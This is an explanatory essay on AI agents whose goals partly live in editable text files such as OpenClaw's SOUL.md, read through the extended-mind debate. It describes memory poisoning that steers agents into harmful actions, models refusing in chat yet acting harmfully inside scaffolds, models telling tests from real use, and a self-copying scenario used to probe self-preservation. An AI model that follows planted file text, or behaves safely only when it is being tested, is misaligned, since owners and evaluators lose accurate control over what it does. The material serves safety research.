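# Safety consequences of locating AI agent goals partly outside model weights

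## What it means for an agent's goals to sit partly outside its weights

An AI agent is a language model together with software that gives it instructions, notes and files, carries out the actions it requests, and stores what it will need next time. The agent's behavior depends on both the model's weights and plain text. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. Normally the developer, the company that trains the model, is the one to change them. Much of the plain text is in files that the agent's owner can open and edit in a minute.

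Some of that text holds facts, such as a colleague's address. Some of it reads more like a goal, such as an order to send a report every Friday or a statement of what the agent cares about. Whether such lines are the agent's goals or only text that passes through it is partly a philosophical question, but it also matters in practice because a safety test can cover the weights and leave out the text.

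Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, define an autonomous agent as a software system in which a language model keeps state between interactions, plans several steps toward a user's goal, calls outside tools, and can act without approval for every step. A model by itself keeps no state. As Perrier and Bennett (2026) point out in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, the model processes only its current input. Software must therefore store anything the agent carries over between interactions and put it back into the model's input.

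### One session of OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, shows the arrangement clearly because most of the text is in ordinary files on the owner's machine. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot. The project changed its name twice in January 2026, after the AI company Anthropic raised trademark concerns. Li and colleagues report that it had over 360,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by late April. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use. The owner talks to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram or a similar service. The agent works with models from several developers, so the same files can be used with different weights.

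Someone who sends prompts straight to one of those models, without memory, tools or surrounding software, is using the bare model. OpenClaw adds a scaffold, the software and text around a model that supply its inputs, carry out its outputs and store its state. The scaffold builds a system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever runs the agent places before the conversation. OpenClaw's *System prompt*, a page of the project's documentation, describes how the software builds a new prompt for every run, with fixed sections on topics such as tools and safety, followed by the contents of files from a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* explains what each file is for.

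| File or folder | What it holds | When the model sees it |
|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, priorities, how to use memory | Every session |
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone, boundaries | Every session |
| USER.md | The user's stable preferences, relationships, current projects | Every session |
| MEMORY.md | A curated summary of lasting facts and decisions | The main private session only |
| Daily notes | A dated log, one file per day | Mostly when the model searches for them |
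| Skills | Instructions, sometimes with scripts, for particular tasks | A short listing always, the full text when the model opens it |

SOUL.md is a personality file, a text file that tells an agent who it is and what it values. OpenClaw advises owners to keep operating rules in AGENTS.md and to use SOUL.md for voice, stance and style, but in practice the two aren't cleanly separated. OpenClaw's default *SOUL.md template* mixes instructions about tone (skip the pleasantries) with what look like values (treat access to someone's messages and home with respect).

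Suppose the owner has put a standing order in AGENTS.md, like the example in OpenClaw's *Standing orders*: every Friday at 4 p.m., compile the data, write a status report and send it to the people concerned. At that time, a timer starts a run. OpenClaw assembles the system prompt, including the standing order, and passes it to the model. The weights turn this input into output that includes a request in a fixed format, such as one to open a spreadsheet. The scaffold opens the spreadsheet, adds its contents to the input and runs the model again, and the process repeats until the report has been sent. The owner then replies that costs should come first from now on. The model outputs a request to add this to USER.md, and the scaffold saves the edit. The next Friday, the new sentence is part of the input, though the weights haven't changed.

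Persistent memory is text that a scaffold saves in one session and loads or retrieves in later ones. OpenClaw encourages its agent to rewrite this memory. The default SOUL.md ends with a statement that the file is the agent's to evolve, and it includes a request to tell the user about any change. OpenClaw also publishes a prompt that an owner can paste in to have the agent rewrite SOUL.md with stronger opinions. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, describe this cycle of loading, acting and rewriting as the centre of the design, and they note that the owner can edit the files directly too. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, also loads a SOUL.md, an AGENTS.md and saved memory at the start of each session. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, an edit to the first two takes effect only after a restart.

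The operator is the person or firm that sets up and runs an agent. A personal agent's operator is usually its owner. A configuration is one combination of weights, scaffold, system prompt and memory contents. Last Friday's agent and next Friday's agent have the same weights but are different configurations.

### What counts as a goal

Here a goal means a state of the agent that steers its behaviour toward an outcome across varied situations, and that helps predict this behaviour when we attribute it to the agent. Varied situations help distinguish a goal from a fixed routine. Suppose the usual source of figures for a Friday report is down. A timed script fails in the same way every week. If an agent looks for the figures elsewhere, asks a colleague, or sends a partial report with a note about the gap, then "it aims to get the report out" predicts behaviour that the wording of its instructions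 does not specify. A single obedient act is much weaker evidence of a goal. An agent that deletes a folder because one email contained an instruction to do so has done damage, but this act alone does not show that it has a new goal.

This is a low bar, one that a chess program would clear, and it carries no suggestion that the agent feels or wants anything.

The definition also leaves open where the goal is, because it refers to a state of the agent, and the agent includes the scaffold. Requiring goals to sit in the weights would settle the question by stipulation, and so would counting every imperative sentence in a file as a goal. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers took the same approach to belief in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They argued that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and that something outside the body might play that role. Wheeler (2011),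 in *In Search of Clarity about Parity*, turns this into a procedure in which one first states what makes something part of a cognitive system, without mentioning location, and then checks where the parts are.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers make their case with two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere, so he looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, since the entry does for him what memory does for her. They add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inward, who has written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. He walks to 51st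 Street because his belief differs from Otto's, and the beliefs differ only because the notebooks do.

The example relies on what philosophers now call the parity principle, according to which an outside process is cognitive if we would call it cognitive were it in the head. The principle does not require a notebook to resemble human memory in detail. Critics of the whole idea point out that people recall the start and end of a list better than the middle, while notebooks show no such effect. On Wheeler's reading, this objection misunderstands the test, which is to imagine the same function, including the notebook's oddities, moved inside the skull. If it would count as memory there, only its location counts against it now, and location is the point in dispute. Wheeler and Clark still disagree about how to decide whether it would count. Clark relies on rough everyday judgement, while Wheeler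 wants a scientific theory of cognition.

The argument has a gap when it is applied to AI agents' goals, because Otto's notebook supplies a belief, while his wish to see the exhibition was in his head all along. Clark and Chalmers mention "extended desire" only in passing, in the case of a waiter who keeps track of a regular customer's favourite meals. The philosopher Brie Gertler, who is herself concerned with desires as well as beliefs, restates the argument as one that aims to show only that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Wheeler reports a closer example from Houghton, in which an architect's intentions about the structure of a building are too detailed to be wholly in the architect's head. But the architect presumably wanted a building before there were any drawings, whereas a line in AGENTS.md can supply the aim itself. Extending the argument to an agent's goals is therefore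 an extrapolation, perhaps a natural one, that the original case does not support on its own.

### Checking the conditions against real files

Clark and Chalmers count only some notebooks as part of a mind, and they list features that make Otto's a clear case. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, its information is directly available, and he automatically endorses what he finds there. They are less sure whether it also matters that he consciously endorsed the entry at some time in the past.

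Take constancy first, and a file that OpenClaw loads every session. SOUL.md does better than the notebook here. Otto has to reach for his pocket, whereas the text of SOUL.md is already in the input whenever the model produces anything. There are exceptions, though, and they are the kind that a tester could easily overlook:

- By default OpenClaw cuts any of these files that runs past 12,000 characters, so part of a long file may never reach the model.
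- Sub-agents, the helper sessions that an agent starts for side tasks, receive AGENTS.md and not SOUL.md.
- A hook, which is a piece of code that runs at a set point, can swap SOUL.md for another persona before the model sees it.
- One setting, which OpenClaw documents alongside standing orders, turns off the automatic loading altogether.

Direct availability raises no difficulty for a loaded file, as there is nothing to fetch.

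The comparison with Otto fits less well for automatic endorsement. Otto believes what he finds in his own handwriting, but a model can only "endorse" a line in the sense that its output conforms to the line without further checking. How far that happens is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on the weights that training produces. OpenClaw describes the safety text in its own system prompt as advisory, meaning that it guides the model but enforces nothing. When Wang and colleagues ensured that hostile text was in the identity files, four models went on to take the harmful action in 61% to 93% of cases.

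Past endorsement is even harder to find. The default SOUL.md comes from the project's authors, and an owner may never have read it. The authors can also revise it. One published version tells the agent to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for, while another version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md* tells it to be careful with external actions and bold with internal ones. Clark and Chalmers call this fourth condition arguable, because a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. An unedited template and a line planted by a stranger both fail the condition, but they may count as part of the agent's goals if the condition is dropped.

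OpenClaw's daily notes fare worse on nearly every point. On an ordinary turn, they reach the model only if it runs a search and the search finds the right passage. Perrier and Bennett distinguish text that is merely stored from text that is active, meaning present in the current state in a way that can affect the next output. If a note records that the owner wants no more contracts with a certain supplier, but no search retrieves it while the agent is drafting such a contract, the note has no influence on the draft. Clark and Chalmers accept that a diary its owner often fails to consult counts less clearly as part of what the owner believes, and that some cases have no definite answer. A short gap in access is not an objection in itself, since Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps, but it becomes one when the information is missing at the moment it would have mattered.

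Perrier and Bennett formally distinguish between an agent having a privacy rule and its task in the input at the same step and having each there at some step during a run. The first implies the second, but the second does not imply the first, because the rule may be in the input only at step one and the task only at step two. An agent can therefore state its rules and describe its task correctly when asked, yet still act without the rule in its input. This makes asking an agent about its goals a poor way to find out what was in the input when it acted.

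### Two sets of weights and two personality files

A small example with invented numbers shows what it would take to locate a goal. Testers give an agent that handles purchases for its owner 100 varied choices (flights, couriers, repairs, software), each between a cheaper, slower option and a more expensive, faster one. They use two sets of weights, A and B, and two personality files. The money file describes the agent as caring about saving its owner money, and the time file describes it as caring about saving time. Each cell shows how many times out of 100 the agent takes the cheaper option.

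| | File decides: money file | File decides: time file | Weights decide: money file | Weights decide: time file | Combination: money file | Combination: time file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| Weights B | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 45 |

If the file determines the agent's behaviour, swapping the file reverses that behaviour and swapping the weights has no effect. If the weights determine it, the agent is thrifty with weights A and hasty with weights B, whichever file the operator loads. Real agents could well be more like the last pair of columns, where swapping the file changes 80 choices with weights A and 10 with weights B.

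Averages are badly misleading in that last case. Across the two files, A and B each take the cheaper option an average of 50 times out of 100, so comparing their average scores would show no difference between the models, even though the weights almost entirely determine whether the file matters. Averaging the file's effect across the two models gives 45 choices, which is not the effect in either model. In such a case, the question "does this model care about money?" has a good answer only when it is asked about a particular configuration.

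Otto and Twin Otto make up a single row of this table, since they have the same brain but different notebooks. That comparison was enough for Clark and Chalmers, who wanted to show that a difference outside the head can make a difference to belief. It can't show how much the brain contributes, because they never vary the brain. Even a result in the first pair of columns would hold only for A and B. A third set of weights, with no training in following instructions, might ignore both files. The 100 choices must also be varied. If they were all about flights, the test would show only that the agent follows an instruction about flights, which isn't enough to show that it has a goal.

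### The rival reading

All of this can also be explained by a goal that sits entirely in the weights. On this reading, the agent's real goal is a disposition it learned in training, roughly to follow the loaded instructions within limits. SOUL.md is an input like any other, and it only supplies the current details of what to do.

Clark and Chalmers considered the same objection to their Otto example. An opponent could say that Otto believes only that the museum is at whatever address is in the notebook, and learns the address when he looks. They reply that this explanation takes "one step too many". Otto always relies on the notebook, so mentioning it in every explanation of what he does is redundant, just as it would be redundant to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

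The reply is weaker for AI agents because it depends on the notebook being constant. If an owner has left the same file unchanged for six months, "the agent tries to save money" is a sufficient description. But an engineer who runs one set of weights under forty different files has a use for the extra term. The rival reading also explains refusals. If a model follows a file about thrift but disregards one about fraud, there is a consistent pattern in which files it follows, and none of the files contains that pattern.

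However, excluding everything an editor could change from an agent's goal also has a drawback. The remaining goal is something like "follow the file", which predicts very little about any particular agent without the file's contents. Clark and Chalmers make a similar complaint about Herbert Simon's suggestion that even a person's internal memory be treated as an external resource. They suspect that this view leaves too little in the mind.

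Both readings fit every number in the table, but they suggest different research. If the goal is a trained disposition, a developer could run the model with many different files, map which ones it follows and to what extent, and then predict its behaviour under a new file. If such maps proved reliable, saying that goals are in files would be little more than a convenient shorthand. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how engineers build these systems, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) do not choose between the readings. They take from Clark and Chalmers the idea that the boundary between agent and environment is a design choice that affects performance, and set aside the claim about minds. That is probably enough for most safety questions, because on either reading an edit to the text can change what the agent does.

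### Three conditional claims about safety

Suppose the behaviour of some deployed agents depends heavily on editable text, as in the first or last pair of columns. People have drawn three consequences for safety from this, and each depends on further assumptions. A real case is evidence for or against them only to the extent that we can tell whether the agent's goal changed or only its action, who was able to change the goal, and how much the weights still determined.

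If goals depend on the text, tests of the bare model may miss the goals of the deployed agent. In the example, the testers could run weights A without a file and find, say, 50 cheaper choices out of 100. They could not infer from that result whether the deployed agent makes 90 or 10. The claim would be much weaker if scores with and without a scaffold were close, or if the models that did best alone also did best inside agents.

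If an agent's goals depend partly on text outside its weights, editing that text can change them without access to training. An owner may do this on purpose. An outsider may do it through memory poisoning, which means getting false or hostile text saved in the agent's persistent memory or files so that it affects later sessions. Evidence that a goal has changed must show that the new text persists into later sessions and steers the agent in situations the text does not spell out; a single bad action is not enough. A model whose weights made it reliably ignore hostile text would block this route, but it would also ignore some legitimate edits if it could not tell the two apart.

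If an agent's goals depend partly on text outside its weights, responsibility spreads to whoever controls that text. For one OpenClaw agent, that could include the people who wrote the default SOUL.md, the operator who edits it, whoever wrote a skill that the operator installs, and an outsider who gets a line into memory. The developer could also share responsibility, because training affects how far the model follows any of them. The agent may have written some of the lines itself, which leaves open who should have checked them. Unlike the other two claims, this one also assumes that responsibility goes with control. A legal system can reject that assumption and place the whole burden on one party, such as the one best able to foresee the harm or pay for it.

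## The thought experiment of a rewritten notebook

Otto's notebook is much easier to tamper with than his brain. Anyone who enters his room while he sleeps can change a line in it. *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, 2024) describes an intruder who changes the museum's address from 53rd Street to 43rd Street. The next day Otto wants to see the exhibition, looks up the address as he always does, and walks to the wrong place. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the intruder has changed what Otto believes without touching him.

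Similar reasoning makes an agent's editable files look like a way into its goals. The steps are:

1. The entries in Otto's notebook play the role for him that stored mental states play for other people.
2. Whatever plays the role of a stored mental state is one.
3. So the entries are among Otto's stored mental states.
4. The stranger's entry plays this role just as the old entry did.
5. So the stranger has changed Otto's stored mental states.

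The first premise is a factual claim about how Otto uses his notebook. The second is a version of functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, regardless of what it is made of. Step 4 is easy to overlook, but Otto's reliance on the old entry does not guarantee that he will rely on the new one.

The argument also has the odd consequence that Otto's belief changes as soon as the stranger rewrites the address. If the notebook is only a tool, his belief changes when he reads the page. Suppose the stranger restores the address a few hours later, before Otto reads it. Then either Otto had a false belief for those hours or nothing happened to him, and his behavior that night could not show which.

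Clark and Chalmers don't draw the conclusion themselves. They list the tampered notebook among several puzzle cases and decline to give a categorical answer to all of them. Much depends on whether a belief requires past endorsement, because Otto never endorsed 43rd Street. Carter (2020), in *Varieties of (Extended) Thought Manipulation*, distinguishes causing someone to acquire an attitude from causing them to lose one. The old address met every condition, so the intruder removed one of Otto's beliefs by erasing it, even if we require past endorsement. We need to drop that requirement only to claim that he also gave Otto a new belief.

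### Three edits

The wrong address does not change Otto's goals. He still wants to see the exhibition and would be annoyed to find himself on 43rd Street. If the argument works, the edit has only given him a false belief.

Suppose the stranger instead forges an entry, in Otto's handwriting, recording Otto's decision to give his savings to the Harbour Fund, which is the stranger's own account. Otto reads it and rings the bank. The argument now depends on an entry being able to play the role of a stored intention, which the museum case doesn't show. But this isn't far-fetched. If Inga remembers on Monday that she decided on Sunday to sell her car, she doesn't usually go through the reasons again. The decision settles the matter and she plans around it. Otto's notebook could do the same for him. If he cancels a holiday to keep the sum intact, and asks a neighbour for a lift to the bank when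 the phone line is busy, then the entry is working as a goal, because it leads him to pursue an outcome by whatever means he can find.

In another case, the stranger writes that Otto will never speak to his sister again. Otto reads the line, thinks of his sister, decides he can't have meant it and crosses it out. Because he did not automatically endorse the entry, it never functioned as a stored mental state, and he acquired neither a belief nor a goal from it. Carter holds that an attitude is not properly a person's own if it bypassed their faculties and they cannot easily give it up. The savings resolution may well meet both conditions, since Otto has no memory of Sunday to set against it. The line about his sister fails the second, since he can easily give it up. But Carter offers the two conditions only as jointly sufficient, so failing one does not show that the stranger respected Otto's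 freedom of thought. The stranger certainly tried to violate it and may have done so in some other way.

Otto disregarded the entry because of his affection for his sister, which is in his head. A model whose training leads it to disregard a line in its own files is in a similar position.

Disregarding a line once may not be enough. If Otto rejects the entry but leaves it in the notebook, he will forget that he rejected it and will have to judge it again tomorrow. An agent that declines to follow a hostile line in one session but leaves it in persistent memory runs the same risk. If it has a 5% chance of following the line in each session, and the sessions are independent, its chance of following the line at least once in 30 sessions is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Real sessions probably aren't independent, since the same weights process the same text each time, so the true figure could be a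 good deal lower, but deleting the line is still safer than refusing it every session.

### Telling a changed goal from a changed belief

What someone chooses depends on both what they expect each option to lead to and which results they prefer, so a single choice can't show which of the two an edit has changed. Philosophers call this difference between beliefs and goals "direction of fit". When a belief doesn't match the world, the belief should change, whereas when a goal doesn't match the world, the agent tries to change the world. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe illustrates this with a shopper who has a list and a detective who follows him, writing down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket holds margarine, the detective has made a mistake in his list, while the shopper has made one in his shopping.

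This suggests testing the agent by giving it the true facts and seeing what it does next. An agent with a false belief will drop the behaviour because it no longer serves the agent's original goal, while an agent with a new goal will use the facts to pursue that goal better.

| Entry | What Otto does | What he does when he learns the facts | What the edit changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is on 43rd Street | Walks to 43rd Street | Learns the real address and goes to 53rd Street | A belief |
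| I have far more money than I need | Gives his savings away | Sees his bank balance and stops | A belief |
| Give my savings to the Harbour Fund | Gives his savings away | Learns that the fund has changed banks and pays into the new account | A goal |
| Never speak to my sister again | Crosses the line out | There is no behaviour to correct | Neither |

The two entries about savings produce the same behaviour until someone shows Otto the facts, so anyone who judged only by his payments could not tell the entries apart.

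One complication is that a resolution can work as evidence. The entry "I have decided to give my savings away" is also a report about Otto's past, and he might act on it only because he generally wants to carry out his own decisions. In that case the stranger has given him a false belief about what he decided rather than a new goal. We could test for this by telling Otto that he never made the decision. If he keeps giving, the entry has become a goal. If he stops, the result is less clear, because people sometimes abandon a real goal when they learn where they got it.

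The other complication is that an agent may hold on to a false belief. For example, the purchasing agent's memory might include a line stating that courier Z is the cheapest. If a tester shows it a current price list on which Z is the most expensive and it still books Z, it may have a goal of favouring Z, or it may trust its memory more than the price list. The tester should therefore also ask it to calculate the delivery cost. If it uses the new price correctly and still books Z, the false belief about price no longer explains the booking. The tester then needs to look at other kinds of choices. The agent more clearly has a goal of favouring Z if it also steers software and repair contracts toward firms with the same owner as Z, and finds another way to book when Z's website is down.

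### Is it like changing the person?

Clark and Chalmers close by remarking that interfering with someone's environment may, in some cases, have the same moral significance as interfering with their person, but they do not argue for this there. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes a bolder claim Chalmers made in 2023, that if the extended-mind hypothesis is right, stealing someone's smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

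The philosopher Neil Levy turned the idea into two ethical parity principles in his book *Neuroethics* (2007). According to the strong principle, because the mind extends into the environment, altering the external props people think with is, other things being equal, ethically on a par with altering their brains. The weak principle, which does not depend on where the mind is, treats the two as on a par only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes in the surroundings.

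Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, points out that the strong principle also requires everything that contributes to the workings of a mind to have the same moral value, which he doubts. A baseball fielder catches a fly ball by moving so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line. Clark describes the fielder and the world as coupled, but nobody concludes that the ball deserves the protection we give to the fielder's visual cortex. DeMarco and Ford (2014), in *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle*, also reject the strong principle, and they substantially modify the weak one. Levy accepts the strong version but, as Heinrichs notes, is willing to settle for the weak one throughout his book. According to a seminar report from UTCP, a philosophy centre at the University of Tokyo, Levy argued that it doesn't matter whether we call extended cognition "mind".

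The weak principle is enough to judge the notebook case. If someone secretly altered a memory in Otto's brain, we would object because he hadn't agreed to it, couldn't tell it had happened, and would end up doing things he would not otherwise have chosen. These reasons also apply to the notebook, though the risk of surgical injury does not. Clowes and colleagues describe a case where most of these reasons don't apply. The maker of an app that supplies facts about women's basketball corrects an error without asking the users. If the app is part of their minds, the maker has edited their beliefs, but they expect the maker to correct errors. So even when an edit alters a mind, we still have to ask whether it is wrong.

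In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, Levy also argues that interventions in the brain are not especially problematic just because they are internal. Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel object that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities and so leave the person with less control over the resulting states. In a seminar on cognitive enhancement, Levy replies that interventions should be judged by how they affect the agent, whatever the means. The forged resolution in the notebook is hard to classify by its route, because it reaches Otto through his eyes, as an argument would, but he gives it about as little scrutiny as he would give a drug.

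In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), Carter and Palermos argue that intentionally compromising someone's computer can plausibly count as personal assault. They reason that intentionally harming a part of a person responsible for their mental faculties is personal assault, and that a well-integrated device can be such a part. In their example, the same malware wrecks two people's laptops. One laptop is new, and the other belongs to someone who has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. On their account, only the second owner is the victim of an assault.

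Their standard for integration is stricter than Clark and Chalmers's. Person and device must affect each other continuously, in feedback loops. A shopping list or a phone's contact list fails because the influence runs only one way, and Otto's notebook may not pass. Among an agent's files, a default SOUL.md that nobody edits is like the shopping list, while a memory file that the agent reads and rewrites every session is closer to the two-year-old laptop.

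Carter and Palermos consider the objection that the owner can replace a laptop. They answer that future bionic limbs may be replaceable too, and smashing one would still seem worse than damaging property. They concede that backups weaken the case for today's hardware, and shift their concern to attacks on online accounts and backups. They conclude only that the idea of extended assault deserves serious consideration. Palermos has since developed related ideas in a book, *Cyborg Rights* (2025). In *Review of Cyborg Rights*, Capriati (2026) worries that rethinking mental and personal integrity in this way could produce an "undue assimilation".

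None of this assumes that editing SOUL.md wrongs the agent. The principles are about people, and those likely to suffer from an edit are the agent's owner and the people it deals with. But a useful counterpart to Levy's weak principle is to ask how far the reasons for guarding a model's weights apply to its files. An unauthorised change in behaviour is equally bad whether it comes through the weights or the files. Changes to files are easier to spot, since an owner can read a new line but can't read a new disposition off the weights, but far more people can reach the files.

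### Coupled, embedded or open to sabotage

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the extended-mind argument rests on a fallacy, which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it is coupled to one. They illustrate this with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician.

Heinrichs reports Lawrence Shapiro's reply that something can be a constituent of a process without the process taking place inside it. On this view, Otto's remembering involves the notebook but does not happen in it, just as arithmetic done with a pencil does not happen in the pencil. Heinrichs thinks this answers the charge, but it weakens the tampering argument. If the mind is a set of processes, a stranger who edits the notebook at night has changed something that Otto will later use to remember, but it is harder to say that he has changed a mental state that was on the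 page. The same reasoning applies to agents. No thinking goes on in SOUL.md or in a file of weights on an idle disk, so on a strict process view the goal is in neither file and exists only when the agent runs.

Robert Rupert objects that we can explain everything about Otto without extending his mind. His *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) defends the view that cognition is embedded, meaning that it depends heavily on outside props without including them. Similarly, understanding Germany's invasion of Poland requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert says we should prefer the embedded view if it explains as much as the extended one, because it is less radical. Clark and Chalmers answer this objection, too, with their "one step too many" reply.

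Rupert also poses a dilemma that bears directly on tampering. Otto can ring directory assistance whenever he needs a number, and he believes what the operator tells him. The condition of past endorsement keeps the theory from implying that he already believes every number in the directory, which would be absurd. But the condition also gives a special status to conscious events inside the head, which the theory's defenders wanted to avoid. William Lycan suggested to Rupert that the defenders could instead require the person to have caused the marks in the outside store. Rupert answers that someone can create an enormous database with a single keystroke without knowing what is in it.

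Both repairs exclude the stranger's entry along with the phone directory, since Otto neither endorsed it nor wrote it. An advocate who uses them to keep the directory out of Otto's mind may therefore have to accept that tampering can remove beliefs but not add them. The advocate can partly avoid this conclusion when Otto reads the forged resolution, agrees with it and copies it onto a fresh page, since the new entry is then there because he endorsed it. An agent can do something similar when it summarises its daily notes and carries a planted line over into its curated memory.

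Kim Sterelny's objection starts from the possibility of sabotage, since a notebook's owner keeps it in a space he shares with other people, some of whom have reasons to deceive him. A careful agent will therefore treat the notebook's entries like things other people tell him, and check them when much depends on them. Inga doesn't need to check her memory for forgery, because nobody else writes in it.

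Clark and Chalmers answer a similar worry by noting that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, and that this mere possibility doesn't deprive her of her beliefs. That is true, but Sterelny's point concerns actual risks, and notebooks are far easier to tamper with than brains. A better reply is that Otto doesn't check his notebook's entries. That may be unwise, but the notebook still guides him as memory guides Inga. Any checking would also have to end with something he trusts without checking.

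Sterelny's point is good advice for people who build agents. If an agent checks a line in its files against other sources before acting on it, the line becomes evidence and stops working as a goal, whether the owner or a stranger wrote it. Otto might notice unfamiliar handwriting in his notebook, but a model receives the owner's and the stranger's sentences as the same kind of text unless the scaffold records who wrote each one.

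### Which safety claims need the strong thesis

The claim that tests of the bare model may miss the deployed agent's goals depends only on the observation that behaviour changes with the file. Rupert could accept that observation as readily as Clark and Chalmers, because it doesn't require the strong thesis that the file is literally part of the agent's mind. Similarly, an examiner who wants to know how someone drives with glasses should test them with their glasses on, and doesn't need to decide first whether glasses are part of the visual system.

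For poisoning to change an agent's goals, the planted line has to function as a goal, and the table of Otto's entries shows why this matters for defence. If the line gives a false account number for one supplier, the damage is mostly confined to payments to that supplier, and supplying the correct number repairs it. If the line instead leads the agent to favour the supplier, accurate information about prices and rules may help the agent find better ways of doing so, and the defender has to find and remove the line. An embedded theorist can say that the file produces a new goal each time the agent loads it. The two descriptions differ over whether an idle agent already has the goal, but an inspector would need to read the file in either case.

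Responsibility depends mainly on who controlled the text and what they could have foreseen. The strong thesis can mislead us about this. Clowes and colleagues imagine a recruiter, Janet, who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the system is only a tool, attention falls on its developer. If it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions are hers, and she seems responsible for them. By the same reasoning, the forged resolution would make Otto responsible for giving his savings away, because the goal was his. Hardly anyone would accept that, since the stranger chose the words and knew what they would do. A carer who left the notebook in a café, knowing that a swindler had been asking about it, would share some of the blame, but the shop that sold Otto the notebook would not.

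## An experiment comparing safety scores with and without a scaffold

One question in the TrustLLM safety test has a language model imagine that it is babysitting and choose between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. The model's choice counts towards a score for trustworthiness. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls tests like this questionnaire-style assessments. Testers send a bare model a short description of a situation, usually with a few fixed options, and take its answers as evidence of how safe it is in general.

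Whether this is good evidence depends on how an agent built on the same weights behaves. Similarly, a questionnaire about extraversion is useful to psychologists only if people who score as extraverts also behave like extraverts. For language models, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think that inferring behaviour from answers relies on an assumption they call scaffold-generalization, which is that a model's answers about described situations carry over to its behaviour in real ones when it runs inside a relevant scaffold.

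The assumption could hold in two ways. A description might put the model into much the same internal state as the real situation would, so that it behaves the same way in both. This is doubtful because models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. Or the model might treat the question as a request to predict its own behaviour. It would then have to predict correctly how it would act inside scaffolds it has never run in, and report that prediction accurately.

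### Four differences between answering and acting

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare a questionnaire with what an agent would receive in the same situation. In the questionnaire, the model reads that its developer will retire its weights tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. The agent's input includes colleagues arranging lunch, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's update to a new model, and a folder of instructions for installing it. Nobody suggests making a copy or tells the agent that the update threatens it.

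Besides this difference in inputs, the outputs differ. The questionnaire allows only yes-or-no answers, while an agent builds its own course of action from small steps such as opening a file or running a command. Each step can look harmless even when the whole sequence is harmful. An agent also interacts with its surroundings over time, so it can try something, see the result and adjust. Finally, internal processing differs because a scaffold can prompt the model to plan, break a task into parts and retrieve saved notes before it chooses an action.

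In their account of interaction, they note that a scaffold writes prompts to direct the agent towards its intended goals. This is the difference that matters most if an agent's goals are partly outside its weights, but they do not single it out, and most of their evidence concerns other things.

Some of that evidence shows that models often change their answers when a tester rewords a question without changing its meaning. A test that gives different results for the same question can't measure a stable tendency very well. Other evidence shows that scaffolds make models more capable. One simple scaffold raised success at the Game of 24, a number puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. Another helped OpenAI's o1-preview beat the median human on 59.1% of a set of machine-learning tasks, up from 13.6%.

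The capability results are weaker evidence than they look, because a scaffold that helps a model solve puzzles might not change its tendencies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do, and studies of refusals give them more direct evidence about tendencies. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out inside an agent scaffold, even without a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found much the same for agents that operate a web browser. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training based on human ratings to a model that had learned to misbehave, and it then behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

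We can't tell from this how large the gap usually is, or whether it comes from the scaffold's instructions or from training that covered chats better than tool use. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their reasoning and evidence preliminary, and concede that it is an open empirical question whether scaffold-generalization holds.

### The same questions, asked four ways

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compares six models' answers to the same questions with and without a scaffold. The models, as they stood in February 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, and DeepSeek V3.2. David Gringras, who has a medical degree and did the work while studying public health at Harvard, borrowed several methods from clinical trials. He publicly registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data,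 which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives a striking result.

He used four benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions:

- BBQ has 800 multiple-choice questions about social bias. Some passages don't say which of two people did something, so the right answer is that we can't know. Others do say, and then the right answer is the person in the passage.
- TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions.
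- XSTest and OR-Bench, which he combined, supply 375 harmless requests that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse.
- A set of 500 opinion questions measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each comes from an imaginary user with known views, and the model scores by not simply agreeing.

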